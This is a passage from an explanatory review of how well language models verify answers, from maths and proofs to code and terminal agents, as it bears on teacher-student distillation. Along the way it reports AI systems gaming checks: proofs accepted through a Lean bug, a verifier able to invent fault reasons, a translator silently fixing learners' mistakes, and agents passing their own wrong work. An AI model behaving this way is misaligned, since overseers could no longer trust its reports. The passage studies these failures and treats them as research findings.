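Satisfiability puzzles can also be easier to check than to solve. The solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One example from Saunders and colleagues has nine variables, so there are 512 possible settings. One clause requires that *g* is false or that *f* or *a* is true. The proposed answer made *g* true and the other two false, so reading that clause is enough to reject it. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, but a checker still reads each clause only once. Computer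 scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve all large puzzles of this kind quickly.

The advantage depends on the form of the answer as well as the subject. A proposed setting of the variables is easy to test, but confirming the answer "no setting works" can be as hard as the original search, because the checker has no setting to test.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Lu and colleagues, who tested verifiers on nine kinds of task, mistakenly write that matrix multiplication, unlike Sudoku and satisfiability, offers no such shortcut. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A student claims that their product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

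Freivalds' check never computes the product. It picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If the claimed product is right, the two always agree. Here are all four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |
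| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |

The check exposes any wrong product with probability at least one half. Suppose *C* differs from the true product by *d* in some row and in column *j*. In that row, the check's two results differ by *d* × *r_j* plus terms that don't involve *r_j*. Changing *r_j* from 0 to 1 changes this difference by *d*, so it can't be zero for both values, and at least one of them exposes the error. Ten checks with fresh random lists miss a wrong product less than once in a thousand times. Unlike the repeated verdicts of one language model, these misses are independent, because the randomness comes from *r* and not from the checker.

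For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the method taught in school. With *n* = 100, that is 30,000 instead of a million, but with *n* = 2, as in the example, it is 12 instead of 8, so multiplying again would have been quicker.

Even there, the check has an advantage over multiplying again if the student learned the error from the teacher. Suppose the teacher always computes 4 × 8 as 33, which would explain the 51. A teacher that multiplies the matrices again gets 51 and accepts the answer. With *r* = (1, 1), the check never needs 4 × 8. It computes 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, compares this with 43 + 51 = 94, and rejects the answer. With *r* = (0, 1), it does need 4 × 8, gets 51 and misses the error. Each check therefore has a one-quarter chance of catching the error instead of one half, and ten checks would catch it 94% of the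 time. The check can catch the error because it can use a different calculation from the one that produced it.

A language model won't necessarily use the faster check. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, satisfiability and mathematics problems than on the other tasks, which included matrix products. A model that has to judge a product can simply multiply the matrices again, and then it gains nothing from the shortcut. The shortcut saves little work on small matrices anyway, so the result doesn't settle whether a model could use Freivalds' check if a prompt asked for it.

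### One verdict against many steps

A model has many chances to go wrong when it writes a solution, while a verdict on that solution is a single choice between right and wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and one wrong step ruins the answer, a ten-step solution comes out right 82% of the time and a 50-step solution only 36%. Cobbe and colleagues observed that models in 2021 had no way to correct their own errors while writing, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

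The checker also sees the whole solution before judging it. In the running problem, a checker can notice that even training every day would give only 7 × 180 = 1,260 metres, less than the student's 1,620. The student could not make this comparison when it wrote "9 days" because it had not yet reached a final answer.

A short answer can take a lot of work to produce. The question "Can this formula be satisfied?" takes one word to answer, but answering it is about as hard as finding values that satisfy the formula. A verifier must examine every step of a 50-step solution to have good reason to accept it, but it can reject the solution as soon as it finds a wrong step.

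Newer models have also changed the comparison, because many of them correct themselves as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already done most of the useful checking. This explanation is plausible, although counting phrases is a crude measure and the two groups differ in other ways. It would be a problem for a teacher of this kind, because the errors left in its solutions, which the student then learns, have already passed one check by the same model.

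### Local tests and a shared false premise

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more exact version of the argument for logical deduction in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They treat a deduction as a route through a network in which each point is a statement and each arrow is a valid inference. A solution is a route from the premises to the conclusion. To check a route, a model has to confirm that it starts at the premises, ends at the conclusion, and follows an arrow at every step. These checks don't depend on one another, so the model can run them all at once.

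This matters because nearly all language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers before each new token. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with a constant number of layers can check a route of any length if the size of its internal representations can grow with the input. Finding a route is harder, because the value of a first step depends on the steps after it. If three valid inferences are open at each of ten steps, perhaps only one of the 59,049 possible routes reaches the conclusion. Checking a given route takes ten lookups. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a fixed number of layers is not enough to find a route in every network. For networks in which some conclusions need several premises at once, this holds even if the model memorised all the arrows in training.

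The proof applies to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass per token, so it can do far more computation. An ordinary computer also finds such routes quickly. The gap between finding a route and checking one therefore exists but is much smaller than for large satisfiability puzzles, and it matters most when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

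The bigger problem for a teacher is where the rules for valid steps come from. In the proof, they are either in the prompt or in the model's memory, and they are correct by definition. If the prompt contains the rules, as with a Sudoku, the teacher can test the student's steps against something neither model supplied. If the rules come from the teacher's memory, the student's steps may come from the same source.

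In the running problem, the student's only wrong step is the one that gives 9 days. If the teacher has also learned to treat that step as valid, every step passes when checked on its own, and the teacher accepts the answer. To find the mistake, the teacher has to use a fact that doesn't appear in the student's reasoning, such as the number of days in a week.

### Learning to judge without learning to answer

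Training a model to judge answers may also take less than training it to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove an extreme version of this claim. Their verifier is a language model whose own probabilities serve as its scores. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to some question before training, and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. The score of the answer is

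*s*(*y*) = β ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)),

where β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training made it more likely, even if it is still very unlikely. A perfect verifier scores every right answer above every wrong one by at least some margin δ. According to the theorem, such a verifier can exist even if training has raised the total probability of right answers by no more than a factor of *e*^(δ/β).

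To see this, suppose we multiply the probability of each right answer by *e*^(δ/β), then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. The ratio of each right answer's probability to each wrong answer's grows by exactly this factor, which gives a margin of δ. Because the scaling only reduces probabilities, the combined probability of the right answers grows by at most the same factor. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a right answer before training and the factor is 10, its chance is now roughly one in 100,000. The model still almost never produces a right answer, even though the verifier ranks all answers correctly.

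The same arithmetic applies to a copied error. Suppose a teacher answers 1,620 metres 80% of the time and 540 metres, the right answer, 20% of the time. If training doubles the weight of the right answer, the probabilities become 67% and 33%. With β = 1, the 540-metre answer scores ln(0.33/0.20), or about 0.5, and the 1,620-metre answer scores ln(0.67/0.80), or about −0.2. The teacher would still usually give the wrong answer, but it would score the right one higher.

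Razin and colleagues tested the idea with Pythia-1B, a small open model, on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The training data paired valid routes with invalid ones. On networks it had not seen, the model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It never produced a valid route itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

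This is good evidence that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate, but the training data identified the valid routes. If a teacher's training data contained the nine-day mistake, nothing in them would indicate that the weight of 540 should rise. The theorem also shows only that a good verifier exists, and ordinary training may find a worse one. Razin and colleagues' main finding is that verifiers of this type depend too heavily on exact wording. When training raises one answer's score, the score of another answer with the same meaning can stay the same or even fall. A teacher trained this way might reject "1,620 metres" and accept "1.62 kilometres".

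### When training uses up the advantage

If a model trains successfully on those of its own answers that it judges best, its answers should catch up with its judgement. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with a pair of equations borrowed in spirit from physics. They measure the solver by its uncertainty *U_s*, which is low when the model gives its own answers a high probability. For the verifier, the model rates several of its answers, discards those with low ratings and keeps the one that it finds most probable for its length. The uncertainty of that answer is *U_v*. With *G* = *U_s* − *U_v* for the gap, they assume that

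d*U_s*/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*) and d*U_v*/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*),

where *t* is training time, *k* and *b* are constants, and α is larger than β (a different β from the one above), so the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d*G*/d*t* = −(α − β)(*kG* − *b*).

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards *b*/*k*, where both uncertainties stop changing. This limit need not be zero, so the verifier can still have some advantage when training no longer helps.

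Curves of this shape fit the results of ten rounds of self-training well for Phi-4-mini, a small model whose accuracy on the competition problems it trained on rose from 30% to 45%. Feng and colleagues saw a related effect when they had three small models write answers after seeing one another's, then trained the models on those answers. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, and the gain from letting the best available verifier choose among a model's answers fell by 26 to 40%.

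Something similar probably happens when a teacher first filters the student's training data and later checks its answers. The filter removes the mistakes the teacher can recognise, so the mistakes the student learns are mostly ones the teacher has already accepted. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and the size of the effect would depend on how many of the student's errors come from the data.

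The equations of Sun and colleagues can't explain why checking should be easier, because they assume that the verifier starts ahead. The team chose the equations' form to match the observed curves rather than deriving it from how neural networks learn. The team also treated low uncertainty as a sign of ability. Accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell in the experiments, but a model can still be consistently wrong on a single question. If it answers the running problem with 1,620 metres in every sample, it has almost no uncertainty and would count as highly capable by this measure.

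## Mathematics and logic puzzles

Checking should have its clearest advantage over generation in mathematics and logic puzzles, where many answers can be tested with little effort and a verifier can examine most solutions step by step. The right answers are also known independently of any model, which makes the gap easy to measure.

### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues, who defined the generation-verification gap, tested base models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models are trained to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The questions included 1,320 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 5,000 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

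The researchers had the model judge answers in several ways. In the multiple-choice version, an answer's score was the probability that the model would call it "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In other versions, the model first wrote a short justification and then gave either a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10.

The smallest models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters solved 11% of the GSM8K problems, and the answers it marked highly were no more accurate than the rest. Song and colleagues conclude that self-checking needs a minimum level of reasoning ability. Their figures suggest a slightly weaker rule, because Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained 3 to 5 points when they kept its best-scoring multiple-choice answers to each question, though it gained less than one point when it had to justify its verdicts.

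On GSM8K, with answers marked out of 10, Qwen-1.5 models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. The relative gap, which adjusts for stronger models having fewer errors to remove, rose from about zero for the smallest model to 15% for the largest, with one dip. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training. But this trend disappeared in the assistant versions of two Qwen families, and most teacher models are assistant versions.

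More recent small assistants do no better. *SIEVE* (Kim, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Asking the models to check their own work didn't improve any model's GSM8K results. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, presumably because it changed right answers to wrong ones, while the changes for the larger models were too small to distinguish from zero.

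Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, studied stronger models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one of them. At least one of the eight was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the improvement available from perfect selection. If *p* is the accuracy of a single solution, then

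(41.9 − *p*)/(54.7 − *p*) = 0.36,

which gives a *p* of about 34.7%. The model's own judgement therefore raised its accuracy by about 7 points, when perfect selection would have raised it by 20. So the gap is positive, despite the "cliff" of the title.

The difference between 54.7% and 41.9% is 11 of the 86 problems, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. Jain also found a larger shortfall for the stronger of the two generators tested, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Choosing is easier than checking in that the model never has to reject every solution. On 39 problems, all eight solutions were wrong, and the model had to choose one anyway. The experiment therefore didn't test whether GPT-5.4-mini would reject a wrong answer, as a teacher checking a single answer needs to do.

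### A stronger checker

A teacher is usually stronger than its student, so it might check the student's answers better than these models checked their own. Song and colleagues tested this by having each Qwen-2 model judge every other Qwen-2 model's GSM8K answers. The table shows the gain in percentage points when the checker scored answers out of 10.

| Author of the answers (accuracy) | Checked by 0.5B | Checked by 1.5B | Checked by 7B | Checked by 72B |
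|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26%) | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B (49%) | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B (76%) | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B (82%) | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

In the top row the answers stay the same and only the checker changes. Replacing the 0.5B model with the 72B model as checker raises the gain from 0.6 to 21.6 points. In the last column the 72B model is always the checker and the author changes. The gain falls from 21.6 points on the weakest author's answers to 2.3 on the 72B model's own. This is partly because the 72B model's answers have fewer errors to remove, but the gain also falls as a share of the author's errors, from 29% to 12%.

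None of the models that wrote these solutions had learned from the 72B model. Distillation would move a student down the last column by making it more accurate and by making its remaining errors more like the teacher's.

The running problem shows why the second change matters. Suppose the teacher always answers 1,620 metres. A small model that has never seen the teacher's work might answer 180, 189 or 1,260, and a teacher that solves the problem again would reject all three because they differ from its own answer. Those rejections would be correct even though the teacher can't solve the problem, but it would also reject 540, the right answer. After distillation, the student answers 1,620 and the teacher accepts it. The stronger model's advantage as a checker comes from problems it can solve and wrong answers it wouldn't give, so it doesn't help with copied errors.

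Song and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Qwen-1.5 7B for three rounds on its own answers, keeping only those that Qwen-1.5 72B accepted. A single answer became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right fell. It didn't fall when the researchers filtered the answers using the true solutions instead. On some questions, the 7B model had settled on a wrong answer that the 72B model accepted.

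*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured catch rates directly by having 15 models each judge answers from all 15. Of its 2,347 mathematics problems, it compared errors only on those that every model sometimes got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the stronger Qwen3-32B. With a catch rate of 17%, a verifier's acceptance can raise the odds that an answer is right by a factor of at most about 1.2, even if the verifier accepts every right answer.

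In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. So a strong student's errors are likely to be hard to catch even when they aren't copied from the teacher.

Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easy problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend as difficulty changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem again, and reject right answers to hard problems because their own solution is wrong. On the hardest problems, more capable verifiers weren't much more accurate. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at around 65%.

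Kim's results also show that a much stronger verifier can do badly. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview checked the six small models' GSM8K answers, it rejected between 0 and 14.4% of the right ones, depending on which model wrote them, and accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong ones from a Gemma model. The 89.5% may come from very few answers, since current models get few GSM8K problems wrong (17 out of 19 would round to it). But because the error rates varied with the model that wrote the answers, a verifier's rates on one model are a poor guide to its rates on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring them again whenever the generator changes, which happens to the student in each round of distillation.

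### Puzzles with a cheap test

Sudoku should be easier to verify than word problems. Song and colleagues used four-by-four puzzles with the digits 1 to 4, and checking one takes only twelve short tests and a comparison with the printed clues. Yet most models gained nothing from verification. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, which got 8.8% of its grids right. Among the grids it accepted, the share was 17 points higher, but about three quarters were still wrong.

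The check's effect varied among models of similar size. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B only 1.2, while Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B did slightly worse with the check than without it. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many worked examples of checking mathematics in their training text but few of checking Sudoku.

The instructions may also have contributed. The sample check that Song and colleagues print with their Sudoku prompt contains errors about the grid. It says the second cell of the first row keeps its clue of 3, when the grid has a 4 there, and it gives the last row as 1, 2, 4, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, 4. Its verdict that the grid is wrong is still correct, because a digit repeats elsewhere, but a model that imitated this example closely would learn to check carelessly.

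*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, on colouring a network so that connected points have different colours, and on planning a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4, which takes three operations to check. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, its results got much worse. When a program that always judges correctly checked the answers instead, the results improved a great deal. Most of that improvement remained when GPT-4 was simply asked to try again after each rejection.

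Stechly and colleagues argue that we can learn little about language models from how hard a problem is for a computer to check, because the models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training. This was a reasonable reading of GPT-4's results, but it doesn't easily explain Qwen-2 72B's large gain on Sudoku or the gains that Lu and colleagues measured on such puzzles. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), even a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, judged its own solutions to puzzles about truth-tellers and liars more accurately than chance. Its accuracy rose when the researchers required more of its repeated verdicts to agree.

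### Written proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with another, so the verifier has to judge the argument. Training on problems with numerical answers doesn't seem to teach this. Shao, Luo and colleagues report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that models rewarded for right final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They conclude that there is no generation-verification gap for proofs written in ordinary language, though they give no measurement of the gap. When they asked their own proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

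They then trained a verifier to check proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier was rewarded for giving similar marks. It could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof a low mark and inventing the reasons, so a second model checked whether the faults it listed were real. Finally, they rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones.

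The finished model wrote proofs, checked them and revised them until one passed all 64 of its own checks or the attempts ran out. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the results and found that the model had usually identified the real faults in the proofs it failed to complete. A model can therefore learn to reject its own wrong proofs, but this one first learned to do so from marks that people had given, which most teachers' training may not include.

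Without such training, checking in a separate conversation isn't enough. *QED* (2026), a system for research-level proofs, at first used the same model to write proofs and, in separate calls, to check them. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own work.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer models on 888 proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral examinations. Several models had written the proofs, and experts had graded them all. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

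| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 55% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% | 32% | 1.6 |

Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge, so these catch rates are probably lower than on an ordinary mix of proofs. Still, three of the five models accepted at least half of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at undergraduate level and equally good ones at doctoral level, but it caught about half as many errors. Across eleven models and 31 shared problems, those that wrote better proofs generally rejected more invalid ones, though some of the best also rejected many valid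 ones.

The kinds of error also differed between writing and checking. When GPT-5.5 failed to write a valid proof, the most common reason was a wrong overall approach or a misreading of the problem (41 of 94 cases), while faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument accounted for 28. But of the 112 invalid proofs that it wrongly accepted, 99 had faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument and only 11 had a wrong approach. Kong and colleagues conclude that avoiding an error when writing doesn't guarantee spotting it when checking. The low number of wrong approaches that GPT-5.5 missed is mildly encouraging, because a teacher has to spot errors that it makes itself. However, the number may be low simply because few of the 888 proofs had a wrong approach, and Kong and colleagues don't report how many did.

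*Hard2Verify* compares more directly how well models catch their own errors and those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own olympiad solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own. Gemini's errors seem to be hard to catch in general, so these results aren't clear evidence that Gemini has a blind spot for its own errors.

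### Repeating a check and varying it

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted only proofs that passed every time. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. If the eight verdicts had been independent, the verifier would have caught practically every invalid proof but accepted only 19% of the valid ones, so it evidently repeats most of its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

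Longer reasoning can be a better use of compute than more verdicts. In Hard2Verify, a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single verdict. When the same model reasoned at length before judging, its score rose from 60 to 71 out of 100. The score combines how often the model catches wrong steps with how often it accepts right ones.

Verdicts also agree less when the question is asked in different ways. Song and colleagues compared the three scoring methods on the same GSM8K answers, and for Qwen-1.5 7B the correlations between them were only 0.18 to 0.39. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each method judged each answer only once. When they kept only answers that passed all three methods, the gain was 9.1 points, compared with 7.5, 4.0 and 1.8 for the methods separately. For Qwen-2 72B it was 3.7 points, compared with 2.3 to 2.5.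 Combining the methods did not make up for one that made results worse, as multiple choice did for Qwen-1.5 14B. The correlations were higher in larger models, at 0.42 to 0.44 for Qwen-1.5 72B, so a large teacher may benefit less from combining methods than a small one.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) took this idea further with olympiad proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They found that verifiers typically missed errors in two ways. Some repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, while others invented the missing part of the argument and accepted the proof as if it had included that part. The researchers had an AI agent search for prompts that avoid these failures. One of the resulting prompts makes use of the second failure by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

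With the strictest single prompt, gpt-oss-120b found the real error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. With twelve prompts combined, it found all but a few, and its results under two of them differed on 51% of the problems. But the search for these prompts had used the same 140 proofs, and rejecting every proof that failed under any one prompt would also reject many valid ones. For practical use, the researchers therefore ran twelve checks with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight checks. On one set of proofs outside the search, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid proofs, from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of much larger models.

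This is encouraging for copied errors, because a different prompt may lead the teacher to a calculation that avoids its usual mistake. But Naik and colleagues didn't test models on errors the models were themselves inclined to make. A teacher that treats a false lemma as true will probably do so under every prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges can even make wrong answers more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

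### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which claims and their proofs are written as code. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The kernel isn't trained on text, so it can't share a teacher's mistakes in reasoning. If a student's proof uses a false lemma that its teacher also treats as true, the teacher may accept the proof, but the kernel will reject it.

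The surrounding software does have loopholes, though they are rare. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success even when no proof had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a stricter checking tool now excludes several other shortcuts.

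A larger problem is that the kernel checks the formal claim, not the original question. In the running problem, a teacher that counts nine running days could state the claim as 180 × 9 = 1,620. The arithmetic is correct, so Lean would accept the proof despite the mistake in translating the problem from English.

Errors in translating mathematics into formal statements can be much harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful, one is false because it allows the set to be empty, and one is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, a leading translation model changed the meaning in 19% of the formal statements it wrote.

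Lean's conventions can also cause translation errors. In the natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines division by zero to give 0. A translator who overlooks this may write a claim that looks right but means something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched various versions of five collections of formal problems and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as claims with a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. They also found omissions that take mathematical understanding to notice, such as a theorem about finite-dimensional spaces whose formal version left out "finite-dimensional".

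Having a model translate the student's answer is especially risky, because the model may correct mistakes as it translates. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks proofs by human learners, translates each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the learner had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean wouldn't accept the step as written, so the system revised the translation until it worked. This removed the mistake, although the system had been instructed to preserve the learner's meaning. A teacher that translates its student's proof could also correct a mistake this way, and then certify a step that the student didn't write.

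Lean therefore protects against copied errors only to the extent that the formal claim comes from outside the two models. If a person writes the claim or reads it carefully, it doesn't matter how the student produces the proof. If the teacher misreads the problem when writing the claim, the kernel can certify a proof of the wrong claim. Reading the claim is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know what to look for, as the empty set example shows.

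## Program code and computer tasks

A model can check code by running it, so it doesn't have to rely on its own reading. If a student's function returns 90 when it should return 120, running it will show 90 whatever the teacher expects. Like a check by Lean's kernel, execution is independent of the teacher, so the teacher's mistakes can't affect the output. But running a program only shows what it does with a given input. Someone, often the teacher, still has to choose the input and work out the correct output.

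### What a passing test settles

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average distance of a runner's sessions in a week, or 0 if there were none. The student's function adds up a list of distances and divides by the length of the list. The student then writes three tests: (180, 180, 180) should give 180, (180, 60) should give 120, and (60) should give 60. All three pass, and they run every line of the program. But with an empty list, the function divides 0 by 0 and crashes. The student left the empty week out of both the program and the tests. A teacher whose own solutions also leave it out would probably write much the same tests.

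Tests may miss a student's error if the teacher misreads the task in the same way. Suppose the task asks for the average daily distance over a week, so three sessions of 180 metres should give 540/7, or about 77 metres. The student divides by the number of sessions and returns 180. A teacher that makes the same mistake may well write a test with the list (180, 180, 180) and an expected answer of 180. The input is well chosen, since a correct program would give a different result, but the test passes because the expected answer contains the student's error. To catch a fault, a test needs both an input on which the program fails and the correct expected answer.

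*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how having a faulty program in the conversation affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of Python exercises. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the collection's own tests, then kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests for each task. The models' own tests caught about 14% of the faults when written in the conversation that already contained the faulty program, and 25% when written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

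The better tests probably caught more faults because of their expected answers, since they were no more numerous than the other tests, ran no more of the code, and often reached the fault less frequently. A model that can see the program seems to treat what the program does as what it should do. Giving the model the task description along with the program raised the catch rate by only about 2 points, while hiding the program raised it by another 13. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, didn't close the gap. A teacher should therefore write its tests before it reads the student's program. This takes almost no extra work, but it can't help if the teacher misreads the task in the same way as the student.

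Even when a test's inputs are good, its expected answers can be wrong. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), language models wrote tests for faulty programs that other language model runs had produced. The tests caught at most about 30% of the faults, even when the models were given inputs known to trigger them and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted individual tests instead of whole test suites. Of the tests that models wrote after seeing a buggy program, only 2.98% failed on that program and passed on the repaired version.

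When models repair real software, the tests they write often don't let the computer decide whether the code is correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The models' test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. A printed value is useful evidence, but the model must still judge whether it is right. Writing more tests didn't bring more success. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told four of the models to write more or fewer tests, the number of solved problems changed by at most 13 out of 500.

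### Ten agents and their first solutions

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands and reading the output. Its tasks are broader than writing one function, and it decides when its work is finished. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten such agents check their work on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks with an official grading program.

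Each agent attempted every task three times. An agent could fix or break its solution after it began checking, so the researchers needed to grade the solution as it stood when the checks began. Three language models read the record of each attempt and identified the command that first completed a solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine, ran the official grader, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own first round of checks.

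The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. The checks caught 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and when the agents flagged a solution as wrong, they were right 92.7% of the time. But only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the checks were correct. The table shows four of the ten agents. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, is the factor by which passing the checks multiplies the odds that a solution is correct.

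| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions caught | Alarms justified | Passed solutions correct | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 99% | 30% | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 92% | 63% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 87% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 85% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 93% | 52% | 2.3 |

An agent's alarms are more reliable than its passes here, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 1,000 first solutions, an average agent gets about 319 right and 681 wrong. When it checks them, it flags 418 of the wrong ones and 31 of the right ones as wrong, and passes the rest. So 418 of its 449 alarms are justified, but only 288 of the 551 solutions it passes are correct. If 80% of first solutions were right and the agent's error rates in checking stayed the same, about 90% of passes would be correct,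 compared with 61% of alarms.

The other reason is that an alarm is stronger evidence than a pass, regardless of the starting accuracy. An alarm multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by about 6, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is right by only 2.3. An alarm usually rests on something definite, such as an error message or a missing file, but a pass means only that the checks the agent chose found no problem.

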